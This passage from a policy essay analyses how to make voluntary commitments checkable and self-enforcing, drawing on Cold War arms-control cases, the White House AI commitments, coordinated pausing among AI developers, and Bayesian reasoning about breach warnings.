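If outsiders cannot see the promised act, the promise should state what the party must publish to show it was done. The White House commitments show the problem with leaving this out. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether each of the 16 companies had kept the commitments. They turned the text into 30 yes/no questions, such as whether a company lets outside experts attack its models to find weaknesses and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, giving a point only if the company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked.

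The companies averaged 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A table in one version of the paper shows full marks for Palantir on this commitment, in which case the average would still be only 23%, with ten companies scoring zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models' capabilities, limitations and risks, but not to document how they kept most other commitments. A company with excellent security would score zero on model-weight security if it published no description of it, and it might have good reason not to, since the details could help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. High scores can mislead too. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images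 and sound, partly because half of them made no models of that kind and received the points anyway.

At least one company met each of the questions on model weights, so some disclosure seems possible without helping thieves much. A company that has done the work has a reason to show it if it easily can, so observers may reasonably suspect those that stay silent. But suspicion is a weak basis for a reputational sanction if the company can reply that it never promised to publish anything. Drafters can prevent this reply by including publication in the commitment, so that failing to report is itself a breach. Wang and colleagues recommend something close to this, such as a report six months after signing that lists what the company did for each commitment.

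### Demonstrative verification

A party can go further and arrange a test of its own compliance, which Patton and Podvig (2025) call *demonstrative verification* in *Verification Without a Treaty*. The party states a clear obligation, publishes a detailed procedure for proving its compliance, and relies on evidence that anyone can obtain, such as commercial satellite images. It needs no agreement with its rivals and no inspectors from them.

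Their main example is a state that has 300 missile silos and promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them. It wants to prove this without revealing which silos are empty. The procedure has four steps:

1. The state publishes a list of all 300 silos and their locations.
2. It makes a secret, numbered list of 200 empty silos and publishes a *hash* of each entry. A hash is a string of characters computed from a text in such a way that nobody can work back to the text, while any change to the text would produce a different string. Each entry needs some secret random characters as well, or outsiders could hash all 300 names and compare the results.
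3. Every six months, a public source of random numbers picks an entry. Patton and Podvig suggest a service run by the University of Chile or the EuroMillions lottery. The draw takes place a day before the demonstration, which they consider too late for the state to remove a missile.
4. The state reveals the entry, outsiders check it against the published hash, and the state shows satellites that the silo is empty.

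Suppose the state secretly keeps 150 missiles in place. It then has only 150 empty silos, so at least 50 of the 200 entries are false if each names a different silo. Each draw has a one-in-four chance of picking a false entry, so the chance of exposure is about 90% after eight draws, or four years. If the state kept only one extra missile, the chance would be about 10% after ten years. The state might instead list some empty silos twice, which outsiders would discover only if draws picked both entries. It could also move 50 missiles out before each demonstration and back afterwards, but Patton and Podvig think that 100 such operations every six months would hardly go unnoticed. The method would therefore probably catch a large violation but miss a small one. The state gives up little secrecy, since ten years of demonstrations would reveal at most 20 empty silos.

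The random draw matters because a party that chooses what to show can hide the rest. In January 2019, Russia exhibited a missile that the United States said violated the intermediate-range treaty, and most NATO governments ignored the event. Outsiders can sometimes judge compliance without a special procedure. In 1991 and 1992, Washington and Moscow each promised to remove nuclear weapons from their surface ships, but neither promised any proof. Patton and Podvig are certain the United States did so, because outsiders can follow its military planning and purchasing. They are much less confident about Russia, although they think it probably complied too.

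### The judge

Someone still has to interpret the evidence. Patton and Podvig observe that governments with the same facts may make an accusation or settle the matter quietly, depending on the politics of the moment. A party that judges its own compliance has an interest in finding that it complied. Meta claimed to have met the White House commitment on sharing information because it had published material about its models, whereas Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Even disinterested judges disagree when the text is vague. Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially gave the same answer in only about three quarters of cases, and they blamed much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording.

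The anti-satellite pledge doesn't need a designated judge because many parties can track the debris. Outsiders can't observe a company's internal security, so a commitment about it should name an outside body to judge compliance and give that body the access it needs. For an if-then commitment, this might be a team that tries to break the safeguards and approves them only if it fails. Some parties will refuse to sign if an outsider may see their secrets. A drafter can persuade more of them to sign by letting each party choose its judge from an agreed list, though this makes the judges somewhat less independent.

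### The exceptions and the changes

Under the White House text, companies should publish safety evaluations "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and pay attention to particular dangers "where relevant". Such exceptions have sensible purposes, but the company alone decides when they apply and need not tell anyone that it has used them. A better exception would be limited and would require the company to disclose when it uses it. For example, the company could withhold a dangerous test result if it said publicly that it had done so and showed the result to the judge.

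A single word can also create an exception. The anti-satellite pledge covers only "testing". In 2008 the United States shot down one of its own failing satellites, saying that the satellite's toxic fuel could endanger people on the ground. A government that did the same today could argue that it was not conducting a test, even if it produced the same debris. A stricter text would forbid destroying any satellite with a missile in peacetime, but states that wanted to keep the option for emergencies might not sign it.

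Most voluntary commitments include no rules for changing them. Bidgood and Revill consider flexibility one of the main attractions of one-sided promises, but also a danger, because a party can suddenly reverse its policy. A notice period preserves much of the flexibility. If a party must announce a change 90 days ahead, others have time to adjust, and they can tell an open revision from a breach that the party tries to excuse by rewriting the text afterwards. This matters for companies that revise their policies often, as Anthropic has done. The drawback is that the party must keep a rule for three months after deciding it is wrong. For partners who want more assurance, Bidgood and Revill recommend measures that are costly and hard to reverse. France, for example, dismantled the plants that had made its nuclear weapons material and invited observers.

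### Rewriting a vague pledge

The White House commitment on model weights, where the companies scored badly, is a good candidate for rewriting. The numbers below are only illustrations, and a real drafter would negotiate them.

| Clause | White House text | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Act | "Invest in cybersecurity" and limit access to people "whose job function requires it" | No more than 50 named people can copy a model's full weights, and every copy needs approval from two of them. The company logs all access. |
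| Threshold | Models "overall more powerful" than the company's best | Every unreleased model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and any smaller one that scores above 60% on a named test of dangerous knowledge |
| Date | No deadline; ends when similar regulations arrive | In full effect from 1 September 2027 until 31 August 2030 |
| Evidence | None promised | Each month the company publishes a hash of its access log. Every six months it reports how many people have access. A report more than 30 days late is a breach. |
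| Judge | None | An auditor named at signing, whom the company can't dismiss before the term ends. A public lottery picks one month's log for the auditor to examine, and the auditor publishes a yes or no on each clause. |
| Exceptions | An "appropriately secure environment" | In an emergency, others may have access for up to 72 hours. The company tells the auditor within a week and counts such cases in its next report. |
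| Changes | No rule | 90 days' public notice. The old text continues to govern anything done before the change takes effect. |

If a report then shows that 63 people have access and mentions no emergency, a customer or journalist can recognise the breach without knowing anything about computer security. The company can't reply that it has invested in cybersecurity, because it promised something more definite. The hashes also prevent the company from editing an old log unnoticed after the lottery has picked it.

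A hash shows that nobody has altered the log since the hash was published, but not that the log was complete, so the auditor would have to compare it with the company's computer systems. The company could also satisfy every clause and still lose its weights to a skilled thief, because the text requires only precautions. A promise that nobody will steal the weights would be simpler, but the company can't guarantee that and might not notice a theft.

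The rewritten pledge would probably attract fewer than 16 signatories. A large laboratory might find 50 people too few to run its research, and a company that trains no large models would have no reason to sign. Raising the limit to 200 would bring some companies back, and outsiders could still check it. Replacing the number with "a limited number" would bring back more, but nobody could then show that a company had exceeded it.

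## Linking several commitments into a package

A promise that would fail by itself may hold if the parties join it to others. In a *linked package*, keeping or breaking one commitment changes what the parties do about the rest. Parties can link commitments in three ways:

- A *conditional* link joins one party's promise to another party's: I continue if you match me.
- A *pooled* link joins several promises by the same party, so that breaking one forfeits cooperation on all of them.
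- A *supporting* link joins a promise of access or reporting to a second promise, which outsiders could not otherwise check.

The government that promised to empty some of its missile silos could use any of these links, and each changes a different term in the formula for deterrence. The government could keep the silos empty only as long as its rival did the same. This conditional link lowers G, the gain from cheating, because the rival would respond by keeping its own missiles. The government could instead agree to lose a trade deal as well if it hid missiles. This pooled link raises s, the share of cooperation that others withdraw, by deliberately creating the spillover that Downs and Jones think rarely happens by itself. Or the government could promise to leave the silo doors open when satellites pass overhead. This supporting link raises p, the chance that others detect a breach and believe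 the evidence.

### Conditional links

American and Soviet leaders experimented with conditional links throughout the Cold War. *Arms Control without Treaties* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) reviews *reciprocal unilateral measures* from 1953 to 1997. One rival takes these actions without any written obligation, usually in the hope that the other will respond in kind. The paper compares three strategies for producing them.

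The psychologist Charles Osgood developed the most patient one from 1959 onwards and called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. Osgood wanted to change the belief on each side that the other was an implacable enemy. One friendly act won't do that, so the initiator announces a series of steps, carries them out on schedule, and continues for a while even if the rival does nothing. The other two strategies, tit-for-tat and conditional reciprocity, require an answer sooner. Bunn and Holloway illustrate all three with the removal of warheads from missiles:

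| | GRIT | Tit-for-tat | Conditional reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening move | Remove 50 warheads, promise more and invite similar steps | Remove 50 warheads and announce only that | Offer to remove 100 if the rival removes 100 or the equivalent |
| Who chooses the answer | The rival | The rival | The initiator |
| If no answer comes | Take further steps for a time | Wait | Pull back |
| If the rival exploits the move | Probably pull back | Retaliate quickly | Pull back |

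Most of the measures that the other side matched were conditional on its doing so. In June 1963, for example, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as the Soviet Union did not. The Soviet Union paused its tests, and the two governments soon negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty. In 1986 Congress cut off money for testing anti-satellite weapons against objects in space, on condition that the Soviet Union continued its own halt. Congress kept some form of this restriction until 1995. Such conditions protect leaders from being accused of giving something away for nothing.

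This record probably makes the strategy look more effective than it is. Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks preceded all the successful conditional measures taken in the 1960s after the Cuban missile crisis, so leaders tended to make such offers when they already expected the rival to accept.

GRIT failed more often but produced the largest result. Between 1953 and 1961, Nikita Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men while threatening the West with missiles. The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev promised to cut 500,000 troops within two years and to withdraw 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, whatever NATO did. The withdrawals exceeded anything NATO had asked for in 14 years of talks. NATO then offered limits on aircraft and helicopters, which it had earlier refused to discuss, and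 gave up a new nuclear missile planned for Germany. Bunn and Holloway judge that no other measure in their survey had such important long-term results. But Soviet officers complained that the West had given too little in return, and Gorbachev had set no condition he could cite in his defence.

A condition must specify whose conduct counts. When Khrushchev halted nuclear tests in March 1958, he reserved the right to resume if the other nuclear powers did not follow. The United States stopped that November, but France began testing in 1960, and the Soviet Union cited the French tests when it resumed in 1961. The initiator also has to ask for something the rival can give. The Carter administration wanted a Soviet concession in return for cancelling the neutron bomb, a weapon the Soviet Union did not have. The administration rejected a Soviet proposal that both sides renounce neutron bombs, under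 which the Soviet Union would have given up no weapons.

Conditional links work mainly through reciprocity. Reputation affects whether the rival believes the offer and whether third parties accept a later claim that the condition has failed. It can't affect third parties in this way if the link is secret. To end the Cuban missile crisis, the United States agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey after the Soviet Union had removed its own from Cuba, provided that Moscow kept the agreement secret. If Washington had left its missiles in place, third parties would not have known that it had broken a promise.

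### Pooled links

The theory of pooled links comes from the economics of price-fixing. Firms that agree to keep prices high cannot ask a court to enforce the agreement, so each keeps to it only because cheating would end the others' cooperation. Firms often face the same competitors in several markets, and Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, asked when this helps them collude. Meeting in several markets makes no difference if the firms and markets are identical and the cost of each unit doesn't depend on how much a firm produces. It can help when the markets differ, because a threat of lost cooperation that is stronger than necessary in one market can make up for a threat that is too weak in another.

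The same reasoning applies to two commitments, A and B. Let G be the gain from breaking each one and L the loss if others find out, and assume for now that they always do. Without a link, the party keeps A if G(A) ≤ L(A), and keeps B if G(B) ≤ L(B). With a pooled link, a party that breaks A loses everything, so it may as well break B too. It therefore keeps both if

G(A) + G(B) ≤ L(A) + L(B)

If A and B are identical, this becomes 2G ≤ 2L, which is the same as the condition for each one separately. Pooling also changes nothing if both would have held anyway, or if both would have failed. It helps only when one promise has a surplus of deterrence that covers the other's shortfall, as in this example:

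| | Gain from breach | Loss if exposed | What the party does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100 | 70 | Breaks A |
| B alone | 40 | 100 | Keeps B |
| A and B pooled | 140 | 170 | Keeps both |

Suppose a party would gain 100 from breaking commitment A and 40 from breaking commitment B, and that the reputational penalties are 70 for A and 100 for B. The penalty for A is 30 less than the gain, while the penalty for B is 60 more, so the party would break A and keep B. If the commitments are linked so that breaking either one brings both penalties, the party would gain 140 and lose 170 by breaking both, so it would keep both. But if breaking A were worth 140, the penalty for A would fall short by 70, which is more than B's surplus of 60. The party would then gain 180 and lose 170 by breaking both, so the link would lead it to break B as well as A.

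Uncertain detection can have the same effect. Suppose there is a single 80% chance that others discover whatever the party has done. The expected loss from breaking both promises is 0.8 × 170 = 136, which is less than the gain of 140, so the party breaks both. Without the link, it would have kept B, since the expected loss of 80 from breaking B exceeds the gain of 40. The link makes things worse because breaking A already puts the whole package at risk, so the party risks nothing more by also breaking B.

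The result changes again if others have a separate 80% chance of detecting each breach. If the party breaks both promises, the chance that others miss both breaches is only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The expected loss rises to 0.96 × 170, or about 163, so the party keeps both promises. It also has no reason to break A alone, which would gain 100 but bring an expected loss of 136. For the party to keep both promises, a separate chance of about 59% for each breach is enough, whereas a single chance of detection would have to be at least 82%.

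Whether the chances of detecting each violation are separate depends on how the violations would be detected. Satellites might reveal hidden missiles and customs records might reveal forbidden exports, and a government that evades one of these sources has not hidden the other violation. But if the same inspector checks both promises, a party that deceives the inspector about one can probably do so about the other.

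The example also assumes that losing both kinds of cooperation hurts exactly as much as the two separate losses added together. Spagnolo (1999), in *On interdependent supergames*, argues that this is usually untrue of real firms, because how much a firm values profit in one market depends on how well it is doing in the others. A second loss then hurts more than the first. Under this assumption, pooling always makes collusion easier, and it may sustain collusion in every market when none would have held alone. For example, a party might gain 100 and lose 80 by breaking either of two promises, so it would break both if they were separate. If losing both kinds of cooperation at once would put it in serious trouble, the combined loss might be 250, which exceeds the combined gain of 200. A small company that depends on a few customers and one large investor may be in this position, but a great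 power rarely is.

All these results depend on partners carrying out the threat. A firm that punishes a cheating competitor by cutting its own prices at least wins some customers. A government that cancels a useful trade deal because the other side hid missiles loses the benefits of the deal, and if Downs and Jones are right, it has no reason to expect the other side to break that deal too. Pooling therefore relies partly on retaliation and shares its main weakness, that each partner would rather leave the punishment to someone else. The threat is more credible if the same partner receives both promises and both sides publicly declared the link at the start, since that partner would damage its own reputation by ignoring a breach.

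### Supporting links

Giving inspectors access can make a package hold when it would otherwise fail. In the example with a single chance of detection, the party breaks both promises if that chance is 80%. If it also lets inspectors in and this raises the chance to 90%, the expected loss rises from 136 to 153 and the party keeps both promises.

One of the most useful supporting promises of the Cold War, not to attack the other side's satellites, began without a written agreement. The Soviet Union had sent the first satellite over other countries in 1957, so it had little basis for objecting when American satellites passed over its own territory. American officials told Congress and the press that they had no intention of destroying Soviet satellites, and neither side attacked the other's. Bunn and Holloway count this as the one success of tit-for-tat before 1972. It produced no disarmament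 by itself, but it let each government observe the other's missiles, and neither could have relied on promises to limit missiles without doing so.

A party that intends to cheat can first break the supporting promise to allow inspections, though. Refusing a visit normally harms its reputation less than letting inspectors find the missiles, and the party can say that it is protecting military secrets. The package therefore needs a rule that treats a refusal as a breach of the commitment the visit was meant to check. This small pooled link is easier to justify than most, because a refusal gives others a reason to doubt the main promise.

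### The 1991 nuclear initiatives

The largest package of voluntary arms commitments began with a television address by President George H. W. Bush on 27 September 1991. A month earlier, a group of Soviet officials had detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup failed, but it left Washington worried about who controlled the Soviet Union's shorter-range nuclear weapons, many of which were in republics that were about to become independent. Bush announced a long list of American cuts and said that he would carry them out whatever Moscow did. He also listed the steps that he hoped the Soviet Union would take. Gorbachev replied eight days later, as Bidgood and Revill describe:

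| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range weapons on land | Eliminate all ground-launched ones | Eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads |
| Ships and attack submarines | Remove short-range weapons, destroy many and store the rest | Remove short-range weapons, destroy some and store the rest |
| Bombers | Take them off alert | Take them off alert and store their weapons |
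| Long-range missiles | Take those due for retirement off alert | Take 503 off alert |
| New weapons | Cancel two mobile missiles and a short-range missile for bombers | Cancel a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers |

Gorbachev also promised to hold no nuclear tests for a year. The first round of cuts covered more than 4,000 American warheads and an expected 10,000 or more Soviet ones. Bush announced another round in January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, responded the next day.

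Both governments had reasons to act besides the linked commitments, so the speed of the Soviet reply is not clear evidence that linking worked. Bush wanted to reduce a federal deficit of $200 billion, and the US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles during a severe economic crisis. Both countries had largely finished modernising their arsenals. The American steps probably mattered most inside the Soviet government, where senior officers doubted that Bush was sincere and had to be persuaded to respond. Bush also helped by sending a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and by telephoning him before speaking on television.

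The package had almost no supporting links. Bush proposed talks on techniques for dismantling warheads, but neither side promised to let the other count them. Seven years later, Bunn and Holloway reported that there was still no comprehensive agreement on how to do so. The two governments had also set no common standard for what counted as removing nuclear weapons from a ship.

*Lopsided Arms Control* (Gottemoeller, 2000) illustrates the result with a conversation in Moscow between Rose Gottemoeller, a former Clinton administration official, and an acquaintance from the Russian navy. He told her that the navy had taken the warheads off its ships but still required the ships to be ready to carry them, and still judged captains by how well their sailors could handle nuclear weapons. She replied that the United States had dropped such training. He didn't believe her, because his navy would never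 have changed its procedures without a formal agreement.

This did not break Russia's promise, since Gorbachev had said nothing about training or equipment. But the United States had wanted Russian ships to lose their ability to use nuclear weapons, and according to this account they kept it. The United States also got no credit for going further than it had promised. Patton and Podvig's doubts about the Russian withdrawals also stem from the lack of any promised proof.

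The complaint had little effect on the existing package. Gottemoeller did not suggest that the United States return its own weapons to ships, and the budgetary reasons for keeping them ashore remained. George W. Bush, then a presidential candidate, wanted to cut long-range weapons without negotiations. Gottemoeller argued that such cuts would leave American intelligence agencies unable to judge the Russian threat unless the two sides at least agreed on guidelines and visited each other's ships. Doubts about whether earlier commitments had been fulfilled thus led her to demand more proof in the next round, as the theory of reputation predicts, even though she had no clear breach to cite.

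### Offers that found no match

Gorbachev's halt to Soviet nuclear tests six years earlier had received no comparable response. He kept extending it for 19 months, while the United States conducted more than 20 tests. He resumed testing only after another American test in February 1987. This persistence followed Osgood's strategy, although Gorbachev had presented the first extension as conditional.

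Reputation is part of the explanation. According to Bidgood and Revill, officials in the Reagan administration remembered Khrushchev's abrupt return to testing in 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again". Khrushchev had reserved the right to resume, so doing so was arguably not a breach, but it still made American officials distrust a different Soviet leader 24 years later. Brewster argues that a new government can often escape its predecessor's record, but Gorbachev had been in office for only a few months and had little record of his own.

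Reagan would probably have refused to join the halt anyway. The United States was developing new nuclear weapons and a missile defence system, and some officials thought the halt was meant to obstruct both. Reagan also told reporters that the Soviet Union had finished its own tests, so a joint halt would prevent the United States from catching up. Gorbachev made refusal more likely by writing to Reagan only a day before announcing the halt publicly. Washington took the short notice as a sign that he expected no agreement. To publish before the Soviet announcement, Reagan's staff rushed out a counteroffer inviting Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada. The Soviet news agency dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

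The invitation offered a supporting link, and in the long run it achieved more than the halt did. Experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and in 1988 they measured tests at each other's sites. This gave both governments a way to check compliance with two older treaties limiting the size of tests, which they ratified in 1990. The halt had helped by putting the subject back on the agenda. Gorbachev's second halt, part of the 1991 package, was better received. It prompted members of Congress from both parties to propose an American moratorium, which became law in October 1992.

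Russia has more recently tried to replace expiring treaties with conditional promises. The first was a moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, which Vladimir Putin explained in letters to several dozen governments in 2019. In October 2020 he added that Russia was ready for mutual inspections, which would have given the moratorium the supporting commitment it lacked. Stefanovich, in the annex to Bidgood and Revill, reports that the United States showed no interest in discussing the offer until early 2022. The United States had left the treaty banning these missiles over an alleged Russian breach, so it had little reason to accept a weaker promise from Russia about them.

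Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025 and deployed Oreshnik missiles in Belarus four months later. Stefanovich thinks the moratorium slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat while it lasted. He also says Russia may have held back because it was unable to build many such missiles.

The other offer concerns New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after it expired, until February 2027. Stefanovich wrote in March 2026 that both countries still seemed to be keeping to them informally. Some in Washington want to exceed the limits because China's arsenal is growing. A conditional link between the United States and Russia does little to counter this pressure, because Russian restraint does not limit China's arsenal.

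### Packages among AI companies

AI companies have a similar problem with competitors outside the bargain. A company that delays a dangerous model loses customers to any competitor that doesn't. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that the leading developers should therefore stop together. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
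2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer secures the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold.

A developer would breach its commitments by hiding a failed test or continuing work after one, but not by failing the test itself, since no developer promised that its models would be harmless. The third step is a conditional link because each developer stops work expecting the others to stop too. The first step is a supporting link because nobody would know that a pause was due without test results.

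Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause. In the first, developers face only public pressure and the risk that an employee will expose them. In the second, they sign a contract with financial penalties. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, who tests their models, tells the others when one fails and decides when work may resume. In the fourth, the law requires all this. Only the first is strictly voluntary, and Alaga and Schuett consider it the easiest to start and the least reliable. They think the shared auditor offers the best balance, because it would apply the same tests to everyone and be less biased than a company testing itself.

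The pooling example suggests a drawback to a shared auditor. If its tests miss a danger at one company, they will probably miss it at every company. Several auditors using different methods would have more independent chances of detecting it. Alaga and Schuett note that several auditors would find more kinds of failure but would struggle to agree on when to stop. A company that had fallen behind might welcome a pause, or try to trigger one, to catch up. An agreement among competitors to stop work may also violate antitrust law, although separate contracts between each company and an auditor might avoid this. The proposal does not specify how dangerous a model must be before everyone stops, which would probably be the hardest point to negotiate.

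*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to examine whether pledges could work in a race to develop AI. Two teams compete for a large prize. A careful team spends a small amount on safety in each round and moves at speed 1. A careless team moves faster, for example at speed 1.5, but with probability r a disaster destroys everything it has won.

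The size of r determines whether there is a problem to solve. Two careful teams share the prize. Two careless teams also share it and get there 1.5 times as fast, but they keep it only with probability 1 − r. They therefore do better than two careful teams if 1.5 × (1 − r) is more than 1, or r is below a third. But a careless team that races a careful one wins the whole prize. If a team thinks its opponent is equally likely to be careful or careless, being careless is the better choice until r reaches about 0.78. When r is between a third and 0.78, both teams would be better off if both were careful, but each is tempted to be careless.

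The model then lets each team offer a pledge to be careful, which takes effect only if the other team also pledges. A team that keeps the pledge can punish one that breaks it by slowing it down, at some cost to its own speed. Han and colleagues simulated a population in which teams tend to copy whichever strategy does well:

- When the risk was low, most teams openly refused to pledge and raced ahead.
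- In the lower part of the problem range, most teams pledged, kept their word and punished those that didn't.
- When the risk was higher still, most teams were careful without any pledge.

The pledges worked best when punishment slowed the punisher only a little. If it slowed the cheat by 1 and the punisher by 0.3, the cheat's speed fell from 1.5 to 0.5 and cheating was rarely worthwhile. If it slowed both by 1, some teams continued to pledge and cheat. Han and colleagues suggest that punishers could instead damage the cheat's public reputation, which would fit Guzman's view that one loses nothing by trusting a cheat less. An outside institution that punished broken pledges produced similar results.

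The model supports the idea that companies should be free to refuse a pledge but face a penalty for breaking one, though it probably makes this look easier than it is. Cheating is always detected in the model, so p is effectively 1. Disasters also harm only the careless team, so a low-risk race may look beneficial to the competitors when in reality it would endanger many other people. The freedom to refuse a pledge is much harder to defend in such a race.

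Two companies have made matching pledges about detection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Later that month, six companies, including these two, signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that also provides for outside auditors.

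The order of events resembles Osgood's strategy, since the first step was unconditional and the response matched it. The pledge mainly supports the other commitments in the package. Evaluators inside a company don't make it slow down or secure its models, but they could let others learn whether it is keeping its other promises. How much they raise p depends on what they may see, whether they may publish it, and whether the company can dismiss them. If OpenAI admitted evaluators on narrower terms than Anthropic, both companies could claim to have kept the pledge, much as the American and Russian navies each removed warheads by their own standard.

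### Designing the package

The first step is to identify which promises would fail on their own. Linking helps only if such a promise can be joined to one that the parties have more than enough reason to keep. The designer should leave out promises whose collapse would hurt everyone. After 1991, for example, the United States would have gained nothing by storing its own warheads less carefully in response to Russian violations, so threatening to do so would have deterred nobody. Arrangements for reporting accidents or guarding dangerous material should continue whatever happens to the rest of the package.

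The parties also don't need to put all the cooperation at risk. In the earlier example, A falls short by 30, while B protects cooperation worth 100. The parties could agree that breaking A forfeits only 40 of that 100. A party that breaks A then loses 70 + 40 = 110, which is more than the 100 it gains, so it keeps its promise if exposure is certain. The remaining 60 is enough to protect B, because breaking B would gain the party only 40.

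Under this limited link, a party that breaks one commitment is also less likely to break the other. At a single 80% chance of detection, the party still breaks A because the expected loss is only 88. But breaking B as well would add 48 to the expected loss and only 40 to the gain, so the party keeps B, whereas under the full link it would have broken both.

False alarms and small lapses give another reason to limit what a breach can forfeit. Suppose that a package contains six promises and that each year there is a 5% chance, for each promise, that an honest party will miss a deadline or face a mistaken accusation. If any such incident ends the whole package, the chance that this happens is about 26% in the first year and 95% within ten years. The parties can avoid this by agreeing in advance on a response to each kind of breach. For a group of AI companies that share security warnings and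 safety research, the responses might look like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A report arrives up to 30 days late, or a company corrects its own error | The company publishes an explanation. Nothing else changes. |
| A company denies evaluators access for more than 14 days | The others treat the promise that the evaluators were checking as broken. |
| An agreed judge finds that a company broke one promise | The others stop sharing research with it for six months but continue to share security warnings. |
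| The judge finds a second breach within two years, or a deliberate attempt to hide one | The company loses all shared research and must apply to rejoin. |

The numbers are illustrative, but their order matters. A company that discovers a small breach should lose less by reporting it than by hiding it, or the package will encourage concealment. A party might also exploit the lower steps by committing many small breaches, so the parties should count repeated breaches together and treat, for example, the third late report in a year as a broken promise.

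Conditional links need similar limits. If a party may stop everything as soon as it believes the other has failed to match it, one mistaken report can end the bargain. A safer text would require the party to complain privately, wait 30 days for an answer, and then suspend only its counterpart to the step it thinks the other side has missed. Under such terms in the 1991 package, if the United States had suspected Russia of keeping nuclear weapons on its ships, it could have paused its own naval withdrawals while continuing to dismantle artillery shells.

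## Proving a breach and deciding whether to publish it

Someone who suspects a breach has to judge how strong the evidence is and then decide whom to tell. The evidence is easy to misjudge because, when breaches are rare, even a good detection system can produce more false alarms than correct warnings.

### How much a warning proves

Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any evidence arrives, that a government has kept missiles it promised to remove. A monitoring system gives a warning in 80% of cases where a government has cheated and in 10% of cases where it has not. Among 1,000 such governments, 100 cheat, and the system catches 80 of them. The other 900 comply, but the system gives false warnings for 90 of them. Only 80 of the 170 warnings are correct, so the chance of a breach after one warning is about 47%.

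A second, independent system with the same error rates would also warn about 64 of the 80 cheats and 9 of the 90 honest governments. Two warnings raise the chance that a government is cheating to 64/73, or about 88%. If the second system gives no warning, the chance falls to about 16%, so an investigator who leaves out that result is hiding strong evidence of innocence.

The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate:

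| Chance of a breach beforehand | After one warning | After two independent warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% |
| 10% | 47% | 88% |
| 50% | 89% | 98% |

This is one reason audiences disagree about the same evidence. One warning nearly convinces people who had put the chance of a breach at 50%, but people who had put it at 1% still have good reason to doubt the charge after two warnings.

These figures hold only if the two systems fail for different reasons. Two seismic stations can confirm that the ground shook, but a small earthquake could mislead both. Suppose that half the time, whatever misled the first system would also mislead the second, and that the second system confirms 90% of correct warnings. Two warnings then raise the chance from 10% to only 62%.

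The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not secretly using civilian nuclear programmes to make weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012), it compares each state's declaration with inspection results, commercial satellite images, trade databases and intelligence from other states. These sources can overlap, for instance if three governments pass on the same defector's account.

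Checking more indicators also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an investigator checks an honest government against 20 unrelated indicators, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, there is an 88% chance that at least one will wrongly suggest a breach. The investigator should therefore report how many indicators showed no sign of a breach.

### The standard for a public charge

An accuser should be more certain when a false charge would do more harm. If a correct charge brings a benefit B and a false one does harm C, the charge is worth making when the chance of a breach exceeds C/(B+C). If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%. Two independent warnings are then not quite enough, but a third would raise the chance of a breach to 98%. A private question does much less harm if the suspicion is wrong, so a 47% chance of a breach is usually enough to justify asking one.

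A false charge also harms the accuser, because audiences that learn of it give less weight to the accuser's later charges. Suppose an audience sees a 10% chance that a party has broken its commitment. If the audience thinks the accuser wrongly accuses 10% of honest parties, an accusation raises its estimate of a breach to 47%. If a false charge has led the audience to put that error rate at 30%, an accusation raises the estimate to only 23%. In February 2003 the American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, inspectors sent by the United States and its allies found no such stockpiles. Governments that want to dismiss an American claim about hidden weapons have since been able to cite this case.

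False charges also weaken deterrence, because a party has less reason to comply if compliance doesn't protect it from the sanction. In the earlier missile example, a government gained 100 by cheating, had an 80% chance of being exposed if it cheated, and would lose 162 if exposed. If false charges impose the same loss on 10% of honest governments, cheating raises the risk of that loss by only 70 percentage points, and the expected loss from cheating falls from 130 to 113. If false charges affect 20% of honest governments, the expected loss from cheating falls to 97, which is less than the gain of 100, so the government does better to cheat.

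Even when the facts are certain, conduct is not a breach if the promise did not cover it, as with the Russian navy's continued training with nuclear weapons after 1991.

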